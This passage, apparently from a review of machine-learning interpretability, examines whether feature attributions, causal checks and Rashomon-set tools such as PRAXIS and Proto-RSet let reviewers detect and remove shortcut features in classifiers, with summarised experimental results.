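The training method determines which of the three lists a reviewer sees. A method that prefers the smallest sum of squared weights will choose (1, 1), while others may choose one column more or less by accident. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this for gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in succession, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The column the first tree happens to pick absorbs most of the signal the columns share. Under simplifying assumptions, its attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one column appears about five times as important as the other, and retraining with a different random seed can reverse the order.

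They report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also warn that when a company uses SHAP to check a model for proxy discrimination, the result can depend on the random seed. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which shows interchangeable features as tied. A reviewer could then spot a possible proxy from a tie, but the average may not describe the model the company then uses. The work is a preprint by independent researchers. A computer checked the proofs, which confirms the logic but not the assumptions.

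An explanation can also name the wrong one of two correlated features. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) considers models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race, and all three are correlated in the data. A second model fitted to imitate the predictions could reproduce most of them with a rule based on race, which would give a false account of how the original model works.

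LIME can avoid this mistake by changing one column while leaving the other alone. But this produces records of people who live in one postcode and belong to the group associated with the other, and the training data contained no such people. The classifier's output for these records may reveal little about how it classifies real people. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of failure.

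### What the impossibility theorems prove

Reviewers often want to know what a classifier would do if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at this question. The proof uses two properties that the methods share. They are complete, which means that the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline $\mu$:

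$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

They are also linear. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever values $f$ takes between 0 and 1.

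| Output as the feature goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then stays level | 1 | No change |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then falls to 0 | 0 | Output falls |

Three models with the same attribution behave in three different ways near the input, and a model with an attribution of zero is sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, a moderately flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model that has both. So if a user has only the attribution to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the input, the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up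 to at most 100%, which is what a coin toss achieves.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks people train in practice. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and compared the attributions with the results of changing the features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. On simple tables, input gradients and LIME could do better. On images, no method did much better than guessing, though these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and changing one pixel rarely affects the output much.

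Several approaches still work despite the theorem. Most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models, and input gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the classifier can also change the feature many times and see how the output changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity are incompatible, since SHAP has both properties.

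### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Feature salience*, whether a reviewer can detect a shortcut from attributions. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, which made the watermark a shortcut. In another, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The table shows how well the resulting networks told dogs from cats, measured by AUC.

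| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, and their performance dropped when it stopped working. If attributions revealed what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out much more for these networks than for the others.

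The watermark stood out for all of the networks. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, and compared the importance given to the watermarked area with the average for the whole picture. The area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Whether the picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as uninformative explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, highlighted the watermark in much the same way.

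A further test reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed as well as before, but three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. These methods were evidently responding to the size of the numbers in the image.

A reviewer using these displays would probably reject all three kinds of network for relying on a watermark, though only one kind did so harmfully. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so some of the importance the displays gave the watermark may have been real. The networks trained on the evenly spread watermark may have responded to it in order to cancel its effect on the picture underneath.

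Suppose one column contains the useful signal plus noise, and a second contains only that noise. The best model subtracts the second column from the first and recovers the signal exactly. The noise column gets a weight of −1, although it can't predict the answer by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A reviewer who removed it as irrelevant would make the model worse, and this can happen even when the reviewer sees the model's exact weights.

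Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with each attribution method at its default settings. Deconvolution, which traces a network's activity back to the pixels, did better in a second experiment, where the shortcut was the brightness of the whole picture. It gave brightness extra importance only for networks that had learned the shortcut. Still, the study weakens a well-known result from 2019, in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark associated with one class of pictures. The highlighting may have reflected how conspicuous the watermark was, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

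### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Better attributions would not help much if the features a classifier uses are unintelligible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that are enough for a classifier to make its decision. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as birds and ships. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the classifier's confidence least, until 5% of the picture's pixels were left.

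One network classified 95.2% of the complete pictures correctly, and 94.8% when it was given only a selected 5% of each picture's pixels. With a random 5%, it scored about 10%, which is chance. Four people averaged 19.2% on the selected pixels, compared with about 94% for people looking at complete pictures. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the pixels sufficient for a classification of "pizza" lay mostly on the plate and the table, and those sufficient for "traffic light" included sky.

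Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the selected pixels and got about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They conclude that these pixels contain real patterns of the dataset that hold for new pictures from the same source. The accuracy may overstate how informative the pixels themselves are, because the original network's confidence guided the selection, and the positions of the selected pixels might therefore reveal its answer to a new network. Another network of the same kind, given the selected pixels without retraining, was only 26% accurate. Even if a set of pixels is enough for a decision, the classifier may also use other pixels when given the whole picture.

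The study still raises a serious problem for feature review, because if a classifier decides from scattered pixels, an accurate display of them will look like nonsense. Carter and colleagues therefore criticise explanation methods designed to match what people expect. The 2026 watermark results make this more worrying, because attributions that follow conspicuous shapes may look sensible even when the classifier uses something else. Averaging several networks, or randomly dropping pixels during training and testing, made the sufficient sets larger, which Carter and colleagues consider a partial improvement.

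### Changing the feature and watching the output

A feature may be listed only because it is common in one class, is conspicuous, or tends to occur with the feature the classifier uses. A causal check tests whether the classifier uses the listed feature by changing only that feature and seeing whether the output changes. In the example of the two postcodes, changing only the group column from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on which of the three classifiers is tested. The check needs no labels, and it offers some protection against deception, since people can make explanations look innocent.

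Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, apply such a check to text classifiers. Their main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, sentence pairs containing "never" are disproportionately contradictions, but this alone does not show that a classifier relies on the word. The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
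2. The programs run on the training data. Only patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data, and again in another part, go forward.
3. The classifier runs on training examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If it still predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes forward.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edits. The classifier relies on the pattern if its probability for the associated label drops clearly and consistently.

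The second stage produced ten patterns, including overlap between the words of the two sentences and negation in the second. The final check confirmed that BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of them and that its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had one of the strongest links to a label, making the odds of that label about ten times higher, but neither network relied on it. A reviewer reading the statistical list would have wrongly concluded that both did.

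Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the classifiers to rely less on the confirmed patterns. The most successful method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed so that word-overlap shortcuts fail. For a separate task, detecting toxic comments, they compared retraining with all ten discovered patterns to retraining with only the nine that passed the strictest causal check. Accuracy for the group with the worst results was 70.7% with ten patterns and 71.8% with nine, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On this task, the causal check was more useful for showing what the network used than for improving the retraining.

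For film reviews, the check found no reliance on any of 13 tested features, most of them presumably words of praise or complaint. The classifier may still have used such words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. An editor would typically replace one word of praise with another, and a classifier that depends on praise would give the same answer. The check detects reliance on a particular wording beyond its meaning, which makes it suitable for finding superficial shortcuts.

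The method can find only patterns that someone can write as a simple program, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. An edit may also change more than its target. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. When several patterns occur together, the language model removes them jointly, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one of them. The check shows only that the classifier uses a feature, so a person must still decide whether that feature is a bad reason for its decisions.

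In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) work with sound recordings, where a list of features is harder to display. They silence parts of a clip or replace them with noise to find which tenths of a second most affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few concepts. A concept stays on the list if at least three of the six models support it.

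One test used five deliberately confounded pairs of sounds, such as applause that always came with laughter. Four of the five classifiers recognised significantly fewer of their target sounds when the accompanying sound was absent, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. For the sound of liquids, which always came with women's speech in training, average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Three of the four shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking) were clear in the final list. The fourth, wind behind birdsong, appeared only as "continuous sound".

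Silencing part of a clip tests whether the classifier relies on that moment, but not whether the words later used to describe the moment identify the sound it relies on. If applause and laughter overlap, silencing that moment removes both. The models that generated the descriptions also made mistakes, such as describing dense applause as an explosion and a small dog's bark as sneezing. Bolaños and colleagues suggest listening to the clips behind an unclear description. To check whether the classifier treats laughter as evidence of applause, a reviewer could then add laughter to a clip without applause and see whether the classifier detects applause.

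### Readable models or explained ones

Rudin proposes avoiding all these difficulties by using a model simple enough to read, so that its list of features is exact. If a model is too complex to read, any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Even if an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know in which cases it is wrong. Rudin adds that explanations often leave out too much. For example, showing which part of an image a classifier uses doesn't show how it uses that part.

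This matters more because, according to Rudin, readable models are not much less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a model of three short rules using age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but being able to read the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more.

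In the later loan-default results, a tree with seven end points matched complicated models, which supports Rudin's claim for tables with meaningful columns. The case is weaker for images and text, which have no obvious columns for a readable model to start from. She wrote in 2018 that image classifiers could have some readability without losing accuracy, but this would tell a reviewer much less than exact weights would.

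Ribeiro and colleagues had argued for explanations two years earlier, on the grounds that many of the most accurate classifiers were unreadable and that a method that works on any classifier lets people compare candidates of different kinds. They also pointed out that a linear model may be unreadable if hundreds or thousands of features matter, as in the hospital readmission model with its 4,000 terms. Even when a model is readable, identical columns and suppressors can mislead someone who knows every weight exactly.

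Rudin's argument about the unreliable 10% is also a stronger objection to using explanations to accept a classifier than to using them to investigate one. A reviewer may accept a bad classifier because its explanation omits a shortcut. But when an explanation includes a suspicious feature, the reviewer can change that feature and will usually find out if the suspicion is wrong. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" printed in the images, and concedes that even an explanation of the model would have exposed the problem.

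Sometimes people can't read a model for commercial reasons. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS indicates that it is a readable formula designed by experts, but the company keeps it as a trade secret.

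## Experiments on producing an alternative after a rejection

When a reviewer rejects a classifier, developers have to supply another that fits the data about as well but uses different features. They can retrain the classifier with a penalty on the features that led to the rejection, or compute many good classifiers beforehand and search for one that doesn't use those features. The second method makes responding to each rejection much faster. Researchers have built tools of both kinds, mostly for tabular data and images. Their experiments provide more evidence about how quickly the tools produce replacements and how accurate those replacements are than about whether a reviewer would end up with the intended classifier.

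### Retraining with a penalty

Ross and colleagues steer a network away from chosen inputs by adding a penalty to its loss. Developers fill in a table $A$ with a row for each training example and a column for each input. They enter 1 where an input should not matter and 0 everywhere else. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

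The first term is the usual loss, which falls as the network gives more probability $\hat{y}$ to the correct class. The middle term grows with the input gradient, or slope of the output, at each input marked 1. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

The penalty applies to slopes of log probabilities because these worked best in practice. The classifier with probability $1/(1+e^{-10x})$ illustrates a possible reason. At $x = 1$, the slope of its probability is almost zero, so penalizing it would have little effect. The summed slope of its two log probabilities at the same point is about −10, which is large enough for a penalty to have an effect.

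Developers also have to choose $\lambda_1$, the strength of the penalty. They usually choose such settings by held-out accuracy, but if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, this method would favour no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the usual loss. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty made the network do no better than guessing.

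Often nobody knows in advance which inputs to mark. For this case they propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which fills in the table automatically:

1. Train a network with no inputs marked.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training examples, and mark every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs.
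4. Mark the inputs on which the new network relies most, keep the old marks, and return to step 3.

The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. An expert then examines the whole series of networks and picks one. Keeping the whole series matters because step 2 marks whatever the previous network used, including features the expert would have approved of. If the first network is the intended classifier, each later round moves away from it.

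On the five-by-five images, where either the corner pixels or the top-middle pixels give the answer, the procedure found both rules. The first network used the corners and the next used the top-middle pixels. A third network had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as it should, because the images contain no third rule. (The penalty for this third network was so strong that Ross and colleagues warn against reading much into its accuracy.)

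They also switched the network from one rule to the other by marking the corners themselves. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, though 50 were enough if every batch of training images included them. At a wide range of settings between the two extremes, the network used a mixture of both rules. A reviewer who asks for a classifier that doesn't use some feature may therefore get one that still uses it, but less.

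The top-middle rule also seems harder to learn. With four possible colours, the four corners can match in only four ways, while the three top-middle pixels can all differ in 24 ways. When the researchers penalised the corners, the network did worse than with ordinary training until it had enough examples. On a small dataset, an alternative may look like a poor classifier only because its rule needs more data.

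Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey patch to one corner of each digit image, is a better test because one of the two rules fails on the test images. When the researchers marked the patches, test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without patches. Find-another-explanation reached that level after one retraining, without anyone marking the patches. But by the last round, the network had sometimes started using the patches again. The penalty discourages the network from using marked inputs but doesn't prevent it, and by then the penalty presumably covered much of the digits too.

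A third dataset joined flower measurements to breast tumour records, so that either part of a row could predict its label. The first network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows, but 81% when the researchers removed the four flower measurements. Later networks in the series had lower training accuracy than the first but higher accuracy on the test rows without flower measurements, so choosing by training accuracy would have favoured the first network over these better ones.

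The results on newsgroup messages were less encouraging. The words the classifiers relied on changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible, but test accuracy was unstable. No experts took part in any of these experiments. For the digits and the flowers, the researchers knew which network was better because they had built test sets in which the shortcut failed.

### Classifiers that disagree on unlabelled data

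DivDis, a method that Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced in 2022, looks for alternatives by comparing answers instead of inputs. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to classify the labelled data correctly. On a separate pool of unlabelled inputs, a penalty pushes the heads' answers towards being statistically independent. For each pair of heads, the penalty is the mutual information

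$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs that one head puts in class $a$ and the other in class $b$.

Suppose there are two classes and each head assigns half the pool to each class. If the heads always agree, the mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if they always disagree, because each head's prediction determines the other's. It falls to zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. It would also be zero if a head put every input in the same class, so a further term keeps each head's mix of predictions close to the mix of labels in the training data.

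Developers then label a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that classifies them correctly. For the five-by-five images, the unlabelled pool would need to include images that satisfy only one of the two conditions. One head might then learn the corner rule and another the top-middle rule, and developers could choose between them with a single correct label.

Find-another-explanation uses only the available data, so developers can apply it even in the hard version of Marks's problem, where they never see an input on which the classifiers disagree. DivDis needs such inputs in its pool, because without them the heads cannot disagree on the pool without making mistakes on data like those they were trained to fit. Its usual last step also needs labels, which both versions of the problem exclude, although a reviewer could instead choose between the heads by reading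 their features.

However, DivDis can separate features that occupy the same part of the input. If every ripe fruit in the training photographs is red and round, colour and shape involve the same pixels, and marking those pixels would discourage the classifier from using either. Two heads can still learn to disagree about a round green fruit. But they may instead disagree about something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and then a few labels will only select the better of two unwanted classifiers.

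### Computing good models in advance

Developers can compute the Rashomon set once and search it after each rejection instead of retraining. For additive models, they can approximate the set by sampling weights near the best ones. Decision trees have no weights to vary, so an algorithm has to work through combinations of questions. Even 20 yes-or-no features allow about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees up to four questions deep.

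*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to do this. A tree's score is its number of errors plus a penalty for each end point, and the margin is a percentage of the lowest score. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, the penalty is 20 errors per end point, and the lowest-scoring tree has four end points and makes 196 errors, which gives it a score of 276. A margin of 3% then admits any tree that scores 284 or less, such as one with four end points and 204 errors or one with three end points and 224 errors. The margin therefore allows a larger loss of accuracy if the tree is simpler.

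For every possible first question, PRAXIS uses a quick tree-building method to estimate how well a complete tree starting with that question could score. If the estimate is worse than the limit, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise it repeats the procedure on both branches. The quick method sometimes misses the best way to complete a tree, so PRAXIS can miss members of the set, but every tree it returns is within the limit. A rule list is a tree in which each question leads directly to a decision on at least one side. With small changes, PRAXIS provably finds every near-best rule list.

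The table compares PRAXIS with SORTeD, an earlier method that finds the exact set. Both searched trees up to five questions deep with a margin of 3%.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 minutes | did not finish |
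| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | did not finish |

Heile and colleagues could check PRAXIS against an exact list on 22 datasets, where it recovered on average at least 98% of the set, and often all of it. The hardest datasets have no exact list. Developers also have to turn each numerical column into yes-or-no questions before the search, and the set will not include trees that need a different cut-off.

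Once developers have the set, they can respond to a reviewer's objection to a feature by using a program to keep only the trees that do not use it. If no trees remain, every tree that PRAXIS found within the margin uses the feature. On each of two datasets, PRAXIS found more than a million trees, which is too many for anyone to read. The reviewer therefore has to express objections as rules that a program can apply, or look at a few trees and hope that they are typical.

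In practice, developers often use AutoML software, which trains many kinds of classifier automatically and returns the one with the best score. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, examined the other near-best classifiers that two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, produce along the way. They gave each package up to two hours per training run on 28 datasets. For each set of near-best classifiers they computed

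$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_f \frac{\text{near-best classifiers with } f \text{ among their top } k \text{ features}}{\text{all near-best classifiers}}.$$

The value is 0 if at least one feature is in the top $k$ for all the classifiers. It is 0.6 if the most widely shared feature is in the top $k$ for only 40% of them.

For AutoGluon, the value was close to zero on most datasets when the margin was small. A reviewer who rejected an AutoGluon classifier because of its main feature would often find the same feature near the top of every alternative. For H2O, the values were much higher and varied more between datasets, so a reviewer would have more to choose from. The comparison is not entirely even, because memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models and because they measured feature importance differently for different kinds of model.

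Woźnica and colleagues take a value of zero as proof that nobody can pick a near-best classifier to support a misleading account of the data. That is too strong, since classifiers that all rank age first may still differ in whether they use race. They call this selective picking x-hacking. It is almost the same operation as feature review, because both involve rejecting equally accurate classifiers for the features they use. But a developer who wants approval can privately search the near-best classifiers for one whose features will look respectable. The reviewer sees only that classifier and cannot tell how many others the developer discarded or why.

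### Removing prototypes from an image classifier

For image classifiers, a complete search of this kind is out of reach. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, make the problem manageable by varying only the last step of the network. Their method, Proto-RSet, works with networks that classify an image by comparing it with prototypes, which are stored patches of training images:

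1. The network turns the image into a grid of number lists, one for each region.
2. It compares each prototype with every region and keeps the highest similarity.
3. It multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight and adds up the results for each class.

A reviewer can look at the prototypes and see, for instance, that the network recognises a species by a patch of beak.

Proto-RSet leaves the prototypes and the rest of the network fixed, so the only unknowns are the weights $w$ in step 3. The loss $\ell$ then has the shape of a bowl with its lowest point at the best weights $w^*$. Close to that point,

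$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{T} H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a table of numbers that describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $\theta$ is the highest acceptable loss, the acceptable weights are those for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{T} H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*).$$

These weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on $w^*$. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves only the part of the ellipsoid where that weight is zero. This part is itself an ellipsoid, so the reviewer can remove other prototypes in the same way. If the weight is not zero anywhere in the ellipsoid, every acceptable classifier uses the prototype, and the software warns the reviewer.

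The table $H$ can be enormous. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes there are 400,000 weights, and $H$ would fill about 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype count only towards its own class, which reduces $H$ to 16 megabytes. (They give figures eight times as large, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.)

A case with two weights shows how removal works. Suppose a classifier has one prototype of a species' beak and one of its eye, with best weights of 0.2 and 0.3. The loss may rise by at most 0.05, and

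$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the beak's weight changes by $d_1$ and the eye's by $d_2$, the loss rises by $2d_1^2 + 3d_1d_2 + 2d_2^2$. Removing the beak sets $d_1 = -0.2$. If the eye's weight stays the same, the loss rises by 0.08, which is too much. But increasing the eye's weight can partly compensate for the removal. The rise is smallest, at 0.035, when $d_2 = 0.15$, which brings the eye's weight to 0.45. This is within the margin and leaves 0.015 for later removals.

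The next table varies this example. The overlap is the 3 in the corners of $H$, which reflects how much the two prototypes respond to the same images.

| Best weight of beak | Overlap | Rise in loss if eye stays at 0.3 | Smallest possible rise | New weight of eye | Can the reviewer remove the beak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.079 | 0.525 | No |
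| 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Removing a prototype has little effect on the classifier's answers when another prototype can replace it. In the last row, the eye replaces the beak, and the classifier gives the same answers as before. This is harmless for beaks and eyes, but if the reviewer had removed a shortcut, the remaining prototype would be a perfect proxy for it. In one of the paper's real examples, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, though the two patches look fairly different.

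Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, cars and dogs with six types of network. Computing the ellipsoid always took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took a few seconds at most. They removed up to 100 prototypes chosen at random, and test accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Most of these prototypes were probably sound and easy to replace, so the result provides little evidence about removing a shortcut that the classifier depends on.

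If a reviewer's demands leave no acceptable weights, Proto-RSet can add prototypes without retraining the network. It picks random patches from the training images to serve as prototypes, then reapplies all the earlier demands. But the new patches come from the same images, so they can show the same shortcut.

### The user study

To test whether ordinary people could use the tool, Donnelly and colleagues built a bird classifier with an obvious fault. They added a coloured square at a random position in the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, using a different colour for each species. They trained many networks on these pictures and picked the one whose accuracy dropped most on normal pictures. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed only a square.

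They then recruited people online to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers rejected 20 who had found no more than two of the 27 prototypes the researchers had listed or had removed more than two prototypes from pictures without a square. On average, the remaining 31 took 33.6 minutes and removed 80.8 prototypes each, three times as many as the researchers had listed. This is presumably because people also removed prototypes that contained only part of a square.

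The researchers used Proto-RSet and three other methods to apply each person's removals. One of the three, ProtoPDebug, is an earlier tool that retrains the network with a penalty on the prototypes a user forbids.

| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points | 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | under 0.1 minutes | −6.4 points | 2.9 |
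| Set them to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points | 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points | 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable, since ProtoPDebug sometimes produced far less accurate networks. Proto-RSet also carried out the instructions more completely. One participant had found all 27 prototypes. After ProtoPDebug retrained the network, squares still dominated 21 prototypes, or 6.3% of the total. After Proto-RSet, they dominated seven, or 0.5%, none of which the participant had marked for removal.

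The researchers told participants what to remove and paid only those who removed enough of it and little else, so the study does not show that people can recognise a shortcut. A real reviewer would see the same 1,509 patches without knowing that coloured squares were the problem, or that there was a problem at all.

The researchers measured accuracy on pictures without squares, where prototypes of squares would have little to respond to. Removing these prototypes lowered accuracy there by only half a point. So the study shows that people could remove the shortcut with little loss of accuracy, but not that the network became better at recognising birds. A test on pictures with squares in the wrong colours would have measured how much harm the shortcut did and how much of it the removals undid.

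### A warning about skin lesions

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven categories, some of them malignant. Their network had 21 prototypes and a test accuracy of 70.4%. The researchers, who are not skin specialists, found ten prototypes that either responded to something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of the ten, and accuracy rose to 71.0%.

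When they tried to remove the tenth prototype, the software warned them that every acceptable classifier needed it. They tested the warning by deleting the prototype by hand, recomputing the set and repeating the other removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%. They conclude that the software can identify unreasonable requests and protect users from unexpected losses.

The result confirms that the warning predicted a loss of accuracy on the test images, but it doesn't show that the request was unreasonable. The prototype seemed to respond to something other than the lesion, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, and the prototype responds to the ruler. The software would give the same warning, even though the classifier would be useless in a clinic where doctors photograph every lesion with a ruler.

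Proto-RSet computes the warning from the training loss, so the more a classifier depends on a shortcut, the harder the shortcut is to remove within a fixed margin and the more likely a warning becomes. In the two-weight example, the software allowed removal when the beak's weight was 0.2 but not when it was 0.3. Donnelly and colleagues partly accounted for this in the user study by raising the margin from the usual 10% of the lowest loss to 20%, because the squares had made the training loss a less reliable guide.

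A reviewer who gets such a warning learns that the prototype matters a great deal for this training data, given the other prototypes available. A dermatologist would have to judge whether it should matter. If it shouldn't, the reviewer can accept a larger loss, ask for new prototypes, or conclude that this collection of images cannot produce a suitable classifier.

### Correcting a shortcut that someone has identified

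When a reviewer can identify the shortcut a classifier relies on, developers need a version that doesn't use it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods for this under hard conditions. Most of its datasets had only 800 training images and 200 validation images, which are held out to choose settings. The shortcut gave the right answer in 98% of the images in one or both classes. One network classified 97.5% of its validation images correctly but only 51% of a balanced test set, barely above chance.

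The methods intervene at different points:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images with and without the shortcut in each class.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever of these groups it currently handles worst.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut, holds the activity constant along it, and retrains the layers that follow.
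- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the slope of the output along it. It is a close relative of the penalty on input gradients, which the study did not test.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

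The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, each counted equally. The two tissue rows use the same kind of image, but the shortcut was tied to both classes in one row and to only one class in the other.

| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
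| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (both classes) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (one class) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

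Most corrections helped, but few came close to solving the problem. CFKD had the best average in six of the study's nine comparisons, yet it did not improve accuracy on one version of the tissue images. Averages can also hide poor results in one group. After CFKD raised average accuracy on smiles to 79.6%, the network still got only 51% right in its worst group.

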